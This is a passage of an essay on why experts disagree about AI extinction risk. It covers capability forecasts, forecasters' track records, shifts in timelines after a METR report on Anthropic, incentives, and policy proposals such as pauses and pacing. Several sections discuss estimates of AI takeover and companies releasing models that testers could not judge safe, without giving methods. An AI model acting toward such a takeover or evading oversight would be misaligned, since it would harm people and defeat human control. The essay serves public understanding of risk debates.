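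The optimists' arguments covered both AI's capabilities and its aims. Ten guests argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Six arguments relied on the idea that people design AI, so it won't have the drives that evolution gave to animals.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found none that were invented, and had reservations about only four. Comparisons between guests are less reliable because some spoke years apart. A guest from 2019 and one from 2026 may seem to disagree about what AI can do only because AI changed in between. Podcast guests also aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

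### Does it all come down to capability?

In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about its future capabilities. He distinguishes people who accept what AI can already do, people who also expect it to do a great deal more, and people who expect it to do approximately everything better than humans within our lifetimes. He expects the last group to see much more danger than the others.

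The studies partly support him, because they suggest that conflicts of values explain little of the disagreement about extinction and that views about capability explain much of it. But the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups agreed that AI would outperform people at nearly all kinds of economically relevant thinking, and their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of about 170. The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy fits his claim better, because five of the seven contradictions between their arguments depend on how gradually AI's abilities will grow. The other two concern recovery from a catastrophic failure and would remain even if they agreed about that growth.

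His claim looks stronger than it is because his last category includes more than capability. People in that category also believe that AI wins any sufficiently open competition and that weapons and laws can't match its intellect. Those beliefs belong to premise 5. If power counts as a capability, most disagreements about existential risk become disagreements about capability by definition.

The sceptics of 2023 may not have been picturing superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to take until 2450 to displace humans may be imagining something like a very good office worker. If so, the disagreement would be about capability. Rosenberg and colleagues list the sceptics' expectations for superintelligence as a question for further research, so their study can't rule this out.

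### Whose forecasts have come true

Worried experts and sceptics made predictions about AI that can now be checked. In its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's 2025 check of the results, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

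Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Some sceptics have acknowledged such misses. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative post about forecasts based on METR's time horizons, now includes a 2026 note in which its author admits they were apparently wrong.

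This record is a good reason to give more weight to people who expected fast progress, at least when they forecast more of it. It is much weaker evidence about danger, since nobody can yet check a forecast of what a superintelligence would do. Someone may correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

Superforecasters have also moved closer to experts on timing. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

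Most people outside the industry expect slower progress. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91% of its staff who responded to a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults surveyed. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which fits thezvi's claim that people are divided over the future, but fits less well with his belief that most people don't know what today's AI can do.

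### Who changed their minds in November

In the weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, people suddenly expected faster AI progress, and their estimates of risk changed. METR published its estimate of a twofold speed-up on November 5. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

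Lifland and colleagues, whose AI Futures Project produced the scenario *AI 2027*, had not expected this. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times, the figure they derive from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Because these forecasts moved so much within a year, they are a poor basis for any plan that depends on a date.

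Paul Christiano's change of mind attracted the most attention. He helped invent the method of training models on human judgements, used to run safety at the American government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures given in a personal capacity, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he stressed that any such number is subjective.

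Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). AI's results in mathematics and computer science had changed his expectations, as had evidence from METR and Anthropic about the pace of progress. The dangers he describes, thezvi points out, are close to those he might have described a decade ago, apart from the timing.

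That makes him a good real-life example of Ana. Multiplying a one-third chance of superintelligence by a one-half chance of takeover gives a risk of about 17% for the coming year, which roughly fits his statement that full speed ahead would mean a risk significantly above 10%. If he had put the chance of superintelligence at 3%, the same calculation would give 1.5%. A new forecast of capability can raise the estimate of near-term risk many times for someone who already accepts the rest of the argument.

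Tadepalli (2026), who had largely confirmed METR's findings, was less willing to draw this conclusion. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* argues that the report is evidence about whether AI research will be automated, not about what comes after. People with long timelines usually doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly become an expert at everything else, because that may require data from other fields. METR didn't study this step, so people who already accepted that AI would soon automate research, but doubted that this would lead to superintelligence, had no reason to change their minds.

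Naam also still thought that data from real work matter more than benchmarks, and thezvi took a position in between. Thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thought that some people were overreacting and that many others were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

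These changes of mind aren't independent evidence. Most of them followed the same report, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and the people concerned know one another well. For example, Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. The article adds that even in this community, most people still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

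If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, some people will wrongly conclude that the alarm was foolish, as thezvi argues in *AI #194*. A small calculation supports him. Suppose an observer equally trusts two forecasters, one who gives the event a 55% chance and one who gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the observer should trust the second forecaster about twice as much as the first, but if it does, the observer should trust the first 11 times as much as the second.

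### Selection, incentives and starting assumptions

People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so safety researchers' answers about the risk partly reflect who chooses that work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 study, and its staff helped find the worried participants. The study can therefore show what divides the two groups, but not how common either view is among experts.

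Incentives affect public statements too. AI companies look more valuable if their products seem about to transform the world, and Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. Critics also question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it depends on the company for access. But several people hold views that differ from what their incentives alone would predict. A board member of the OpenAI Foundation, for example, has little to gain commercially from asking the industry to slow down.

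Starting assumptions seem to matter more than forecasts of capability. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. This group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. Both starting points are based on real history, and a forecast about coding agents gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

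People also trust different sources. Richard Hanania, who thinks AI is a normal technology, says people who share this view look at market indicators, while those who expect AI to transform or destroy the world listen to the industry. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he cites Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work as a reason for caution about the industry's charts. Each group can therefore see plenty of new evidence but little that would change its mind.

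Participants on both sides of the 2023 study also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer changing their mind would suggest that they had seen important new information. If many people reason this way, one alarming report can shift a whole community's views more than its contents justify.

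### From forecasts to policy

People who expect superintelligence soon see lack of time as the main constraint. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to work out how to align a superhuman researcher before they build one. Christiano would also slow down now, partly because a company that discovers it has built a dangerous model can't safely wait if another country may steal it in the meantime, so security has to improve first.

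Others want the ability to slow down later. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, according to Clark's newsletter. Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, has doubts about present methods, so people can support pacing without being confident in those methods.

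Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In November Amodei set out a five-part plan for legislation, which thezvi mentions in *AI #197*. It would require AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

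How much a 90-day wait before each step towards superintelligence would achieve depends on how quickly those steps are forecast to happen. In *AI 2027*, the three steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence take nine months in total. The waits would double that, giving researchers and governments nine more months to find problems. If the same steps took 15 years, the waits would make very little difference to safety or progress.

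Companies may fail to slow down even if they agree with the forecasts. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win customers and researchers. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks when a new model proved extremely good at hacking. It later released the model, Astra, even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez also cites a finding that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so laws that bind every company may be easier to pass than voluntary restraint is to maintain.

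People who expect slower change tend to favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand attacks and accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor take this approach. Helping hospitals repair their software is useful against both criminals and a superintelligence, though probably far less effective against a superintelligence. Toby Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of AGI, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. Anyone that uncertain has reason to fund both quick precautions and slower work, such as training new researchers.

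Forecasts and policy views are less closely linked than these examples suggest. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is fairly unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he tells Shapira that he still supports a pause, mainly because he fears that a handful of companies will gain too much power. He would even halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals, research that most people who fear extinction consider essential.

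Low estimates can also justify a lot of caution. If Ben's catastrophe meant extinction, his 0.3% would equal more than 20 million expected deaths, which would amply justify paying for testing and better security. It may not justify a long pause, because delaying useful AI could also lead to deaths, for instance by holding up new medicines. One sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills most of humanity, because both were far too high.
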